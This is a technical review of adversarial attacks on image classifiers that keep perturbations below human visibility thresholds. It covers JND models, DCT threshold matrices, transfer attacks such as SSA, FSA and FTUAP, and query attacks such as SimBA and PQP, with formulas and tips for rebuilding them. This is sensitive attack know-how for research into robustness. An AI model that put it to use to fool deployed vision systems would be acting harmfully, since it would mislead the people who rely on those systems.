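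The limits for the finest patterns depend most on the choice of data. An earlier experiment with much larger gratings found higher sensitivity, and Ahumada and Peterson give alternative constants for it (193 instead of 94.7, and 1.67 instead of 3.125). These constants lower the limit for (7,7) from 17.2 levels to 3.1, and for (1,3) from 1.6 to 0.8. They recommend the stricter constants to anyone who wants to be sure that errors stay invisible. These constants may also suit attacks better, because a perturbation usually covers the whole picture.

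The assumption that every grey level adds the same amount of light is also doubtful. On an ordinary monitor, luminance rises roughly as the 2.2nd power of the pixel value, a relationship called gamma. One step near mid-grey therefore changes the light by a larger percentage than the assumption implies, and the lowest threshold falls from 1.35 grey levels to about 0.6.

### Viewing distance

At 60 cm, one degree of vision spans 33 of the assumed pixels. At 30 cm it spans half as many, so every pattern has half its former frequency in cycles per degree. Pattern (7,7) goes from 20.4 to 10.2, much closer to the frequency that people see best. The same equations give these thresholds, in grey levels, at three distances:

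| Pattern | 30 cm | 60 cm | 120 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), block average | 41.6 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| (1,3) | 2.1 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| (0,7) | 1.5 | 4.5 | 43.9 |
| (7,7) | 3.2 | 17.2 | over 255 |

An attack that changes (7,7) by the full 60 cm limit would therefore reach more than five times the 30 cm threshold. Doubling the picture's size has the same effect as halving the viewing distance, because it also halves the frequencies. Sharper screens raise the frequencies. At 60 cm, a screen with 160 pixels per inch gives the frequencies in the 120 cm column, and the finest patterns disappear.

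The model fails in the top row, since a block 42 levels lighter than its neighbours would be obvious at 30 cm. Ahumada and Peterson warned that the parabola is not valid at low frequencies, where real sensitivity declines only slowly. The 1993 revision therefore keeps the threshold constant below the best frequency. This also removes the top row's prediction that coarse errors become easier to see as the viewer steps back. With this change alone, the limit for the block average would be about 1.4 levels at every distance, a third of what the printed matrix allows.

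Watson and colleagues directly tested the effect of viewing distance at 16, 32 and 64 pixels per degree, which nearly match the three columns. In their forced-choice test, viewers chose which of two time intervals contained the pattern. The threshold was the contrast at which viewers chose correctly 82% of the time, or about 64% detection after allowing for guesses.

One parabola fitted the results reasonably well at all three distances, but only when the researchers allowed the peak sensitivity to change. The peak was 51 at the nearest distance, 56 at the middle one and 30 at the farthest. A single block seen from far away is so small that it is harder to detect than its frequency alone would suggest. The data are limited, especially for the farthest distance, where one person provided nearly all of the measurements.

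### Many patterns at once

Each threshold applies to one pattern shown alone, but an attack can change all 64 coefficients in every block. The DCT preserves the sum of squares, so the total size of such a change is easy to calculate. If every coefficient changes by its printed limit, the typical (root-mean-square) change is 23.5 levels per pixel and the PSNR is 20.7 decibels. The randomly spread noise that looked obvious in Quan and colleagues' example had a PSNR of 19.46 decibels. However, the six finest patterns account for 45% of the noise power in the change calculated here, so it would be harder to see from 60 cm than its PSNR suggests.

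Viewers can also combine faint evidence from different places. Watson (1993), in *DCTune*, a method for adapting JPEG compression to individual pictures, first divides each error by its visibility threshold. An error exactly at the threshold then has a size of 1 JND. He combines the errors $d_k$ at one frequency over all blocks $k$ by

$$p=\left(\sum_k |d_k|^4\right)^{1/4}.$$

The exponent 4 comes from experiments on how detection improves as a pattern covers more area. If all 784 blocks of a 224 by 224 picture contain an error of 1 JND at the same frequency, the combined error is $784^{1/4}$, or 5.3 JNDs.

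The 1993 revision by Ahumada and colleagues uses the same rule and multiplies the thresholds by 1/4, the value for an area of 16 by 16 blocks. However, it starts from higher single-block thresholds. For Deng and Karam's screen, the revised limits are 0.8 levels for the block average, 1.0 for (1,3) and 5.4 for (7,7), compared with 4.3, 1.6 and 17.2 in the printed matrix. Under this model, a perturbation that reaches the printed limits across a large area would be visible at any of the three frequencies.

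### Colour

Ahumada and Peterson's original model covers only luminance. The revision adds a red-green channel and a blue channel, and an error counts as visible if it exceeds the threshold in any of the three. For coarse patterns, the red-green threshold is 0.36 times the luminance threshold, on the model's own scales.

This catches some changes that a greyscale map misses. For example, an attack that raises red and blue by 8.8 levels and lowers green by the same amount shifts the colour towards magenta. On Ahumada and colleagues' example monitor, this shift is about 1.3 times the red-green threshold in a single block and about 5 times the threshold over an area of 16 by 16 blocks.

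### Adjusting the thresholds to the picture

Deng and Karam use the same matrix for every picture. This suits their attack, which searches for one perturbation that works on any picture, but it doesn't account for how much change each picture can hide. Watson's *DCTune* adjusts the thresholds separately in each block, first for brightness and then for contrast.

His brightness rule multiplies every threshold in the block by

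$$\left(\frac{X(0,0)}{1024}\right)^{0.649},$$

where 1024 is the value of $X(0,0)$ for a block of average level 128. In a block of average level 192 the thresholds rise by 30%, and at level 64 they fall by 36%. The spatial formula for luminance adaptation does the opposite in dark areas and raises the threshold.

Gamma explains part of this conflict. On an ordinary monitor, a step of one grey level adds less than half as much light at level 64 as at level 128, so the same change in light spans more levels at 64. With this correction, Watson's rule lowers the threshold at level 64 by about 15% instead of 36%, which still disagrees with the spatial formula. *Visually optimal DCT quantization matrices for individual images* describes Watson's power law as accurate above about 10 candelas per square metre, so the law is least reliable in the darkest areas.

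The contrast rule lets a strong pattern in the picture hide a change to the same pattern. If $t$ is the threshold after the brightness adjustment and $X$ is the coefficient in the original picture, the new threshold is

$$m=\max\left(t,\;|X|^{w}\,t^{\,1-w}\right),\qquad w=0.7.$$

With $w = 0$ there would be no masking, and with $w = 1$ the threshold would grow in proportion to the coefficient. In a mid-grey block of gravel where the coefficient for (1,3) is 100, the threshold rises from 6.32 to 43.7, or from 1.6 grey levels to 10.9. In a smooth block where the coefficient is 2, the threshold stays at 6.32. Watson leaves the block average out of this step because the brightness rule already covers it.

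Later measurements suggest that an exponent of 0.7 exaggerates the masking. Watson and colleagues showed an observer one DCT pattern on top of another and found that the same rule fit best with an exponent of 0.32. With that exponent, the threshold in the gravel block would rise to only 3.9 grey levels. They also found that a pattern can hide others with different frequencies, which the 1993 rule ignores. When they added this effect, the exponent became 0.40 and the unexplained variance fell by 46%. All of these masking data came from one observer, who was also one of the researchers.

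In some trials, a faint pattern made an identical pattern easier to see, an effect known from other experiments with gratings. Watson and colleagues left these trials out of the fit because they did not expect the effect in natural pictures, whose content is irregular. A perturbation that reinforces a faint, regular texture might still be more visible than the rule predicts.

Another problem is that a block can contain both an edge and a smooth area. If a roofline crosses a block of sky, the edge produces large coefficients at many frequencies, and Watson's rule raises the thresholds for all of them. But every DCT pattern covers the whole block, so a change that the roofline was supposed to hide also adds ripples to the sky beside it.

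*Improved estimation for just-noticeable visual distortion* (Zhang, Lin and Xue, 2005) sorts blocks into smooth, edge and texture classes before setting the amount of masking. It also replaces Watson's brightness rule with a roughly parabolic curve. This curve raises thresholds in both dark and bright blocks and agrees better with the spatial formula. *Spatial just noticeable distortion profile for image in DCT domain* (Wei and Ngan, 2008) also uses block classes, adds a correction for gamma and sets the model's parameters with its own viewing experiment.

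Wang, Feng and colleagues used the 2005 model by Zhang, Lin and Xue for their frequency attack. They describe its threshold as a contrast sensitivity factor multiplied by a contrast masking factor, both calculated for each 8-by-8 block. Their thresholds can therefore rise in textured blocks, whereas Deng and Karam's stay the same everywhere. They compute the thresholds from a greyscale copy of the picture, as in their spatial attack.

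Wang, Feng and colleagues leave out details needed to rebuild the attack, including the model's constants and the assumed viewing distance. Their printed DCT matrix also swaps the two indices inside the cosine, so it doesn't preserve the sum of squares as a DCT should. Using a standard DCT fixes that error, but the missing distance matters more because the thresholds for fine patterns can change severalfold between 30 and 60 cm.

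## How are transfer attacks kept within JND limits?

The transfer attacks described here use an existing gradient attack to determine whether to raise or lower each pixel value, and a JND map to set the size of the change. Wang, Feng and colleagues designed their method this way so that it would work with any gradient attack.

### The base attacks

Let $x$ be the original image, $y$ its correct label and $J$ the loss, a number that measures the substitute model's error. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss, FGSM's single step to the altered image $x^*$ is

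$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient, so a pixel value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. If the loss is roughly linear over such small distances, this is the strongest perturbation that a uniform bound allows, because every value moves as far as it can in the harmful direction.

The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes $T$ steps of size $\varepsilon/T$, which together can't exceed $\varepsilon$. A related attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes larger steps and corrects them afterwards. Guo and colleagues write it as

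$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is a projection, which moves the image back to the nearest permitted one. With a uniform bound, the projection simply clips any change larger than $\varepsilon$.

The Momentum Iterative Method (MIM, also called MI-FGSM) replaces the current gradient with a running total:

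$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\|_1}.$$

The denominator is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so each step adds a gradient of the same total size. Wang, Feng and colleagues set $\mu$ to 1, which gives old gradients the same weight as new ones. A direction that appears in only one step then has little influence, so the perturbation depends less on quirks of the substitute model. DIM reduces this dependence further by computing the gradient, with probability 0.7 at each step, on a resized and padded copy of the image.

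Newer attacks mostly improve the direction of the perturbation. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared seven base attacks in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, with ResNet-50 as the substitute and a bound of 16/255. OPS, a 2025 attack that uses gradients from many points around the current image, averaged a 96% success rate, compared with 43% for MIM. Both averages include results on the substitute itself. The JND attacks of 2020 used much weaker base attacks than those now available.

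A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker computes once and can add to any picture. The standard method, UAP, goes through a set of training images and adjusts the pattern whenever it fails to fool the substitute on one of them. After each adjustment, UAP clips the pattern to the uniform bound.

*On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) notes that most tests of transfer attacks assume knowledge of the target's training data and its list of labels. Wang, Feng and colleagues, for example, used Inception-v3 as the substitute for six targets, all trained on the same ImageNet labels. Three of the targets were versions of Inception-v3 also trained on adversarial examples. Their attack is black-box in that it doesn't use the targets' weights, but the substitute has more in common with the targets than an attacker could count on against an unknown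 system.

### Scaling each step by the map

The simplest change to a base attack is to multiply each step by the JND map. AdvJND, the white-box attack from Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, first squares the thresholds and rescales them to fit an ordinary epsilon. For example, if three pixels have thresholds of 3, 6 and 12 levels, their squares are 9, 36 and 144. If the largest is rescaled to an epsilon of 16, the pixels can change by up to 1, 4 and 16 levels.

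The smooth pixel now changes by a third of its threshold and the textured one by more than its threshold. If every threshold in the picture were halved, the attack would produce the same changes, but the textured pixel would then change by 2.7 times its threshold.

Wang, Feng and colleagues keep the thresholds in brightness levels. Their spatial structure-aware (SSA) attack computes the map once and repeats the step

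$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{\alpha_0}{T} \cdot JND \odot \mathrm{sign}(g_t),$$

where $\odot$ means that each pixel value has its own multiplication and $\alpha_0$ is the JND multiplier. Under the same straight-line assumption that justifies FGSM, moving each pixel value by its own limit is the strongest perturbation that such a set of limits allows. If every threshold were the same, the attack would reduce to the ordinary one.

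The $T$ steps together can change a pixel value by at most $\alpha_0$ times its threshold. The attack's formal definition limits every change to the threshold itself, which would mean $\alpha_0 = 1$, but in the main experiments the researchers used 2.2 with FGSM, 2.3 with MIM and 2.35 with DIM. They chose these values to match the success rates of the ordinary attacks, which had an epsilon of 14.

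The researchers justify the larger multipliers by saying that "exceeding JND thresholds occasionally" did little visible harm in informal studies. But FGSM exceeds them more than occasionally, because it takes only one step, which changes every pixel value with a non-zero gradient by 2.2 times its threshold unless the value reaches the end of the brightness range.

Over ten steps, some of the changes to a pixel value cancel out. At a multiplier of 2.35, a value that moves up in seven steps and down in three ends up changed by 0.94 of its threshold, but with eight steps up and two down the change is 1.41 times the threshold. So a pixel value stays within its threshold only if no more than seven of its ten steps go the same way. Momentum makes that less likely because it keeps the direction steadier.

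The map still changes where the noise goes. At a multiplier of 2.35, a pixel can change by more than the uniform 14 levels only if its threshold is above 6. The limits for four kinds of pixel are:

| Pixel | JND in levels | Limit at a multiplier of 2.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, mid-grey background | 3.0 | 7.1 |
| Smooth, white background | 6.0 | 14.1 |
| Textured, background level 170, contrast 52 | 8.8 | 20.7 |
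| Smooth, black background | 20.0 | 47.0 |

These thresholds come from the corrected spatial formulas. The attack halves the uniform limit on plain mid-grey and more than triples it on plain black. Changes to black areas therefore risk being visible, especially since the threshold of 20 there may already be too high.

The printed algorithm also stops as soon as $f$, listed as the black-box model, returns a wrong label. Taken literally, this would require querying the target at every step, which a pure transfer attack doesn't do. It would also produce a different altered image for each target, but the researchers report one set of image-quality scores for all six. They probably ran a fixed number of steps or checked the label on the substitute. When rebuilding the attack, it is safer to run all ten steps, because an attack that stops once it fools the substitute may be too weak to fool other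 models.

### Carrying the gradient into the DCT domain

The frequency structure-aware (FSA) attack, also from Wang, Feng and colleagues, changes DCT coefficients instead of pixels. For each picture it works as follows:

1. Split each colour channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and compute their DCT coefficients. Compute the frequency thresholds.
2. Use the base attack to compute the gradient for every pixel value on the substitute.
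3. Convert each block of this gradient into a gradient for the 64 coefficients.
4. Change each coefficient by its threshold times its gradient times $\beta_0/T$, where $\beta_0$ is a scaling factor.
5. Convert the coefficients back into pixels and repeat from step 2, up to $T$ times.

The third step is simpler than it sounds. If $D$ is the 8-by-8 DCT matrix and $X$ holds a block's coefficients, the block's pixels are $x = D^T X D$. Raising the coefficient $X_{uv}$ by 1 therefore changes pixel $(i,j)$ by $D_{ui}D_{vj}$. To find the coefficient's effect on the loss, the attack multiplies each pixel's gradient by that pixel's change and adds up the results:

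$$G_{uv} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} g_{ij}\, D_{ui} D_{vj}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad G = D\,g\,D^T.$$

This is the formula for the DCT, so the gradient for the coefficients is the DCT of the gradient for the pixels. If all 64 pixels in a block have a gradient of 0.01, the coefficient for the block average has a gradient of 0.08 and every other coefficient has a gradient of 0. If the gradient changes sign from pixel to pixel, most of it goes to the coefficients for the finest patterns.

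The printed rule for the fourth step is

$$X_{t+1} = X_t + \frac{\beta_0}{T} \cdot JND_f \odot G_t.$$

Unlike the spatial rule, the printed rule for coefficients has no sign function, so each coefficient changes in proportion to its threshold times its gradient. Suppose a coarse pattern has a threshold of 6 and a gradient of 1, and a fine pattern has a threshold of 60 and a gradient of 0.01. With the sign function, the two coefficients would change in the ratio 6 to 60, but under the printed rule the ratio is 6 to 0.6. The rule therefore mainly changes patterns that strongly affect the network, even if people can see them easily. A coefficient with a large gradient can also pass its threshold, because the algorithm doesn't clip the result.

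The researchers appear to have left out the sign function, judging by their scaling factors. They used a $\beta_0$ of 50 with FGSM, 6.0 with MIM and 6.5 with DIM, whereas the spatial multiplier hardly varied. With the sign function, a factor of 50 would have moved almost every coefficient by 50 times its threshold and ruined the pictures, but viewers rated these pictures well above the ordinary FGSM ones. Without the sign function, $\beta_0$ also has to compensate for the size of the gradient, which differs between base attacks.

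Yet the printed formulas can't be complete either. Inception-v3 takes images with 268,203 pixel values, and MIM scales each new gradient so that its absolute values add up to 1, so they average less than four millionths. Even if all ten gradients were identical, a $\beta_0$ of 6 would change the average coefficient by less than a thousandth of its threshold, and rounding to whole brightness levels would erase nearly all of the perturbation. The code must scale the gradient differently, perhaps by dividing by the mean absolute value instead of the sum.

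For this reason, $\beta_0$ is not a JND multiplier, and a $\beta_0$ of 6.5 doesn't measure how far any coefficient moved from its original value. The spatial attack's $\alpha_0$ of 2.35, by contrast, is the largest possible change in JNDs.

### Clipping to the map

An attacker who wants a firm limit can build the map into the projection. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the invisibility of adversarial examples with perceptually adaptive perturbation*, do this in their Perceptual Sensitive Attack (PS Attack), which they developed at the Beijing Institute of Technology. They include the JND map in the p-norm and project the perturbation onto the region that the map allows around the original picture. For the l-infinity norm, the natural form of this limit is

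$$\max_i \frac{|\delta_i|}{JND_i} \le c,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel value $i$. The attack then clips each change to at most $c$ times its own threshold. PS Attack also has an adjustable "visual coefficient" that trades invisibility against transfer, a role that $c$ plays in this formula. With a coefficient above 1, even a clipped attack allows changes that the vision model expects people to see.

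Clipping and scaling can set the same limit but produce different perturbations. For example, a wall pixel might have a threshold of 3 and a gravel pixel a threshold of 8.8, both with a multiplier of 1. If a clipped attack uses steps of 1.6 levels, the wall pixel reaches its limit after two steps and the gravel pixel after six. In the SSA attack, the same pixels move by 0.3 and 0.88 levels per step, and they reach their limits only if all ten steps go the same way. At the same multiplier, a clipped attack can therefore use more of the permitted change, which should make it stronger but also easier to see.

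Deng and Karam clip DCT coefficients in their frequency-tuned universal perturbation, FTUAP. They start from UAP and train the perturbation on 10,000 ImageNet images, with five passes for most networks and ten for the Inception networks. A fixed layer in front of the substitute model converts the coefficients into pixels, so backpropagation gives the gradient for each coefficient directly. After each update, the attack clips every coefficient to the limit that the printed matrix lists for its DCT pattern.

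The perturbation for a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture has 150,528 coefficients but only 64 different limits. The same ripple may fall on gravel in one photograph and on sky in another, where it is easier to see.

Deng and Karam can also switch off a group of patterns by setting its limits to 0. They sort the patterns by the sum of their two indices:

| Band | Sum of indices | Number of patterns | Typical appearance |
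|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 3 | 10 | Patches of false colour |
| Middle | 4 to 10 | 44 | Fine spiral textures |
| High | 11 to 14 | 10 | Sparse but locally strong marks |

Among the single bands, the middle one fooled the networks most often, partly because it contains more than two thirds of the patterns and so gives the attack much more freedom. Deng and Karam recommend the version that combines the middle and high bands for its balance of strength and invisibility.

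Leaving out the low band also avoids the printed matrix's overly generous limit on the average brightness of a block.

FTUAP limits the coefficients, which doesn't directly limit the pixels. An ordinary universal perturbation with a bound of 10 can't change any pixel by more than 10 levels, and many pixels change by close to that amount. In FTUAP, if all 64 coefficients in a block reached their limits with the worst combination of signs, a pixel near the centre would change by about 150 levels. This is very unlikely, but it explains why the perturbation's l-infinity norm can be large even if every coefficient is within its limit.

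The JND limits mainly restrict the coarser patterns. Deng and Karam's histograms show many coefficients exactly at the limit for the block average and for pattern (0,3), while those for finer patterns lie closer to zero. Without clipping, training would apparently have made the coefficients for coarse patterns larger. For the finest patterns, the limit is often looser than necessary for the attack, so the perturbation contains less noise than it would if every coefficient were at its limit.

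Very bright and very dark areas cause a further problem for both frequency attacks. If the finest pattern, (7,7), reaches its limit of 17.2 levels on a pure white background, only the darkening half of the pattern remains, because pixels can't become brighter than 255. The block average then falls by about 3.5 levels, a coarse change that the limit for (7,7) wasn't meant to allow. An attack can avoid this by checking the coefficients again after it clips the pixels to the valid range, but neither published procedure includes such a check.

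### Adding a cost for visible changes

A third approach is to let the attack exceed the thresholds at a cost. Instead of only increasing the classifier's error, the attack minimises

$$-J(x+\delta, y) + \kappa \sum_i \max(0,\; |\delta_i| - JND_i),$$

where $\kappa$ sets the price of visible change. Changes below the threshold cost nothing. A change of 10 levels costs 1.2 at the gravel pixel with a threshold of 8.8, but 7 at the wall pixel with a threshold of 3. The attack can still change the wall pixel by 10 levels if this increases the error enough.

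Penalizing visible changes instead of forbidding them allows a few visible pixels in pictures that are hard to attack, while easy ones need none. The attacker can start with a high penalty and lower it until the attack works. In a transfer attack, however, the attacker can check success only on the substitute, and a perturbation that barely fools the substitute often fails on the target. The penalty therefore needs to be lower than the level at which the attack first fools the substitute, and how much lower depends on the unknown target.

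Dai and colleagues use a penalty without any vision model. Their method, ST, is an add-on for existing transfer attacks that keeps the uniform bound and minimises

$$-J(x+\delta, y) + \lambda \|\delta\|_\infty.$$

They observed that ordinary attacks push many pixel values all the way to the bound, which causes coloured speckles and rings around edges. To counter this, ST keeps a correction $v$ for each pixel value and subtracts it from the base attack's direction $u$ before clipping:

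$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi(\delta_t + \alpha u_t - \alpha v_t).$$

The correction is larger where the perturbation is larger. If the corrections add up to more than a limit set by $\lambda$, ST shrinks them all by the same amount, setting the small ones to 0, so the corrections that remain mainly reduce the largest changes. The largest change usually stays at epsilon, but fewer pixels seem to reach it. Dai and colleagues suggest that this is why image quality improves, but they haven't established it.

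They present ST partly as an alternative to handcrafted vision models. Using a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, as the substitute, they compared PS Attack with several attacks that don't use a JND map. When they adjusted epsilon to match the success rates, PS Attack scored worse on image-quality metrics than ST combined with OPS. A stronger base attack can reach the same success rate with a smaller perturbation, and that may matter more than where the perturbation goes.

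The comparison doesn't show whether the JND map itself helps, because it changes both the base attack and the way of limiting the perturbation. It includes OPS with and without ST but not OPS with a JND map, which would be a direct test since PS Attack is an addition to other attacks.

Few recent transfer attacks use JND maps. Of the stealthy transfer attacks that Dai and colleagues review, only PS Attack (2023) does. TESSER (2025) smooths the perturbation to remove fine detail, CAME (2024) uses maps of the image regions that matter to several classifiers, and DiffAttack (2025) makes its changes inside an image generator.

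### Three uses of a JND map

A method with "JND" in its name doesn't necessarily keep its changes below what people can detect. *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images* (2021), for example, uses the term for a change just large enough to fool the machine. The attacks that do model human vision use the map as a hard limit, a step weight or a penalty:

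| Use of the map | What it guarantees | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | No change exceeds the multiplier times its threshold | PS Attack for pixels; Deng and Karam's FTUAP for DCT coefficients |
| Step weight | More change where thresholds are higher, but a limit in JNDs only if each step has a fixed size in JNDs | AdvJND; SSA, with a limit of $\alpha_0$ JNDs; FSA, with no fixed limit |
| Penalty in the loss | No fixed limit, only a higher cost for visible changes | The loss above with a JND map; ST uses a uniform penalty instead |

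How much an error in the JND map matters depends on how the attack uses the map. If all of a model's thresholds were twice as high as they should be, FTUAP would allow changes twice as large as intended, because it applies the thresholds without rescaling them. The SSA attack would produce the same pictures, because the researchers chose its multiplier to match a given success rate and would have chosen one half as large.

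## How are query attacks built around a visibility limit?

A query attack uses the target model's outputs to choose between possible changes to the image, so it doesn't need a substitute model that resembles the target. The attacker still decides which changes to try and how strong to make them. A map of just-noticeable differences (JNDs) can guide both decisions if the attacker measures changes in JNDs instead of brightness levels.

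### Measuring the perturbation in JNDs

Let $J_i$ be the visibility threshold of pixel value $i$, and write the change to that value as

$$\delta_i = J_i z_i.$$

The new variable $z_i$ is the change in JNDs. If a wall pixel has a threshold of 3 levels and a gravel pixel has a threshold of 8.8, both have $z_i = 1$ when they change by exactly their thresholds. Because thresholds are positive,

$$|z_i| \le c \quad\text{is equivalent to}\quad |\delta_i| \le c J_i.$$

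A uniform bound on $z$ is therefore a JND bound on the image, and $c$ is the JND multiplier. An attacker can use an existing query attack to search for $z$ and multiply $z$ by the JND map just before sending each image. None of the experiments described below tested this method.

The change of coordinates also rescales the gradient. If $\ell$ is the classifier's error, then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = J_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \delta_i},$$

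because raising $z_i$ by 1 moves the pixel by $J_i$ levels. Suppose that one extra level at either pixel raises the error by 0.01. One extra JND then raises it by 0.03 at the wall pixel and by 0.088 at the gravel pixel, so the gravel pixel gives the attacker more for the same visibility.

A query attacker doesn't have to compute this product. Natural evolution strategies (NES), a common score-based method, sends $m$ noisy copies of the image and averages their noise patterns, weighting each by the error that it caused. In the new coordinates, the estimate is

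$$\nabla_z \ell \approx \frac{1}{m\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \ell\big(x + J \odot (z+\eta_k)\big)\,\eta_k,$$

where each $\eta_k$ is a random pattern with standard deviation $\sigma$. The noise that reaches the target is $J \odot \eta_k$, which is strong in gravel and faint on the wall, so the target's answers already include the rescaling.

How far each pixel moves depends on the type of step. A sign step changes every $z_i$ by the same amount, so the gravel pixel moves 2.9 times as many levels as the wall pixel. Wang, Feng and colleagues use this spatial rule in their transfer attack. A step proportional to the gradient includes the threshold as a factor twice, once in the gradient and once in the conversion back to levels. If the two pixels have equal gradients in levels, the gravel pixel moves 8.6 times as far.

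If the classifier's error is roughly linear over such small changes, a just-noticeable-difference (JND) bound lets an attack raise it by at most $c\sum_i J_i |g_i|$, where $J_i$ is the visibility threshold at pixel $i$, $c$ scales the thresholds, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the error per intensity level. A uniform bound of $\varepsilon$ levels per pixel allows at most $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. If the classifier's sensitivity is unrelated to the thresholds, the two bounds allow about the same increase for the same average allowance per pixel. The JND bound allows a larger increase if the classifier relies mostly on textured areas, where thresholds are higher, and a smaller one if it relies mostly on smooth areas.

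The method also works with DCT coefficients, with the frequency thresholds replacing $J$. It does not require a classifier, so it could also be used for query attacks on networks that predict image quality, which *Exploring Vulnerabilities of No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models* (2024) studies.

Rounding can erase an attack's small steps, because most systems accept only whole brightness levels. With a multiplier of 1, the wall pixel has seven possible changes, from −3 to 3. A step of 0.1 JND at that pixel is 0.3 levels, which rounding removes.

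### Searching along wave patterns

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes a score-based attack called SimBA that doesn't estimate a gradient. It starts with a list of directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to all the others. A direction can be a single pixel value or a DCT pattern that covers the whole picture. The attack picks a direction at random, adds a step of size $\varepsilon$ along it, and keeps the change if the probability of the correct class falls. Otherwise it tries the opposite step.

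*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) still calls SimBA a strong baseline, and gives this bound on the perturbation after $T$ steps:

$$\|\delta_T\|_2^2 \le T\varepsilon^2.$$

The bound holds because the directions are at right angles, so the squares of the accepted steps simply add up.

It limits the l2 norm but not visibility. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a step of 0.2 changes a single pixel value by 51 levels. Along a DCT pattern that covers one colour channel of a 224 by 224 picture, the same step makes a ripple with an amplitude of about 0.46 levels. A version based on just-noticeable differences (JND) would replace the fixed step $\varepsilon$ with $c$ times the visibility threshold for each direction. If the attacker saves the image in whole levels, rounding removes a ripple of 0.46 levels. The first query would then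 return the original probabilities, and the attack would need larger steps or several patterns at once.

Query attacks often favour coarse patterns because random changes to them fool networks more often than random changes to all patterns. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, added random noise of equal total size to 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using either all DCT patterns or only the coarsest. The noise fooled ResNet-50 most often when it used about the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction. That leaves 28 by 28 patterns per colour channel, or 2,352 numbers to search instead of 150,528. They suggest that networks rely on coarse patterns because these contain most of the information that defines an object.

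They also ran NES with noise from the lower half of the frequencies in each direction. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, the median number of queries fell from 22,389 to 12,444, and the success rate rose from 94.7% to 98.6%. The average l2 norm hardly changed, at 6.85 for ordinary noise and 6.92 for low-frequency noise.

Perturbations with the same l2 norm can differ in visibility. At Deng and Karam's viewing distance of 60 cm, the 28 by 28 patterns reach at most about 2 cycles per degree in each direction. Ordinary pixel noise spreads its power evenly up to about 16 cycles per degree, and people see much of that range poorly. Deng and Karam's matrix therefore allows much larger changes to the finest patterns than to coarse ones.

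The coarse patterns also need a somewhat larger change. When Guo, Frank and Weinberger ran the white-box Carlini and Wagner attack, it always succeeded, both with all patterns and with only the 28 by 28 coarsest, but the typical change per pixel value rose from 1.3 levels to 2.1. They judged all of these perturbations imperceptible by looking at example images, without a viewing test. That may be correct for the white-box images, because a change of 2.1 levels spread over hundreds of patterns makes each pattern very faint, but a query attack that stops early leaves a stronger perturbation.

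A frequency JND map would work against this way of saving queries because it gives the smallest steps to patterns that people see well, which include many of the patterns that fool networks most easily.

### Choosing where to make the changes

Another way to hide a perturbation is to close part of the picture to the search. Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual quality-preserving black-box attack against deep learning image classifiers*, choose the open part with SSIM. Their attack, PQP, repeats these steps:

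1. Compute how much a small change at each pixel would alter the SSIM between the current image and the original. The attacker has both images, so this costs no queries.
2. Keep the 66% of pixels where SSIM would change least.
3. Pick 20 of these pixels at random and change each by one level, with the same sign in all three colour channels to avoid abrupt shifts in hue.
4. Query the target with this change and with its opposite, and keep the version that brings the output closer to the attacker's goal.
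5. If neither helps, draw new pixels. After 20 failures, accept a change anyway, so that the attack doesn't get stuck.

SSIM reproduces some of the effect of masking because it compares the noise with the contrast already present. In a small window with brightness variance $\sigma^2$, noise of variance $n^2$ that is unrelated to the picture gives roughly

$$\mathrm{SSIM} \approx \frac{2\sigma^2 + C}{2\sigma^2 + n^2 + C},$$

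provided that the average brightness stays the same. The usual constant $C$ is 58.5 for images with 256 levels. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 levels reduces SSIM to 0.70 on a perfectly smooth wall, but only to 0.99 in gravel with a standard deviation of 30.

Gragnaniello and colleagues tested how many pixels an attack on a face-recognition network should be allowed to change. The attack had to make the network mistake a photograph of one person for another person while keeping SSIM at 0.95 or higher. It succeeded 72% of the time when it could change every pixel, 94.2% when it could change 66% of them, and 98% when it could change 33%. The restriction helped because changes to the permitted pixels lowered SSIM more slowly.

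Limiting which pixels the attack could change also raised the average number of queries, from 10,636 when it could change any pixel to 13,265 and then 18,348. The first figure is probably too low, since the average includes only successful attacks and the unrestricted attack may have succeeded mainly on easier pictures.

On small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, PQP made a ResNet-32 network choose the least likely class in 98.6% of cases, with 1,593 queries on average. The next fastest black-box attack with a high success rate needed 5,467. The test required whole-number brightness levels and an SSIM of at least 0.95, and a query-limited version of NES succeeded only 8.7% of the time. When the researchers dropped both requirements, NES always succeeded and needed about as many queries as PQP, but its average SSIM was 0.880, compared with 0.990 for PQP. Many of these NES images would have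 broken the SSIM limit, so rounding can't be the only reason NES failed earlier.

Gragnaniello and colleagues argue that their restriction weakens the attack only slightly, because classifiers rely on the same edges and textures that hide noise. Under the linear approximation above, a JND bound is stronger than a uniform one when this is true. Their evidence is a few maps of the pixels that most influence a VGG-16 network, so it's unclear how often this holds.

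*Saliency Attack* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) changes pixels only inside the main object in the picture, which a separate neural network finds. The attack starts with blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, raises or lowers the pixel values in each by about 13 levels, and records the effect on the class scores. It then divides the most influential block into smaller ones and continues within it as long as the score improves. The final perturbation usually covers about 3% to 4% of the picture.

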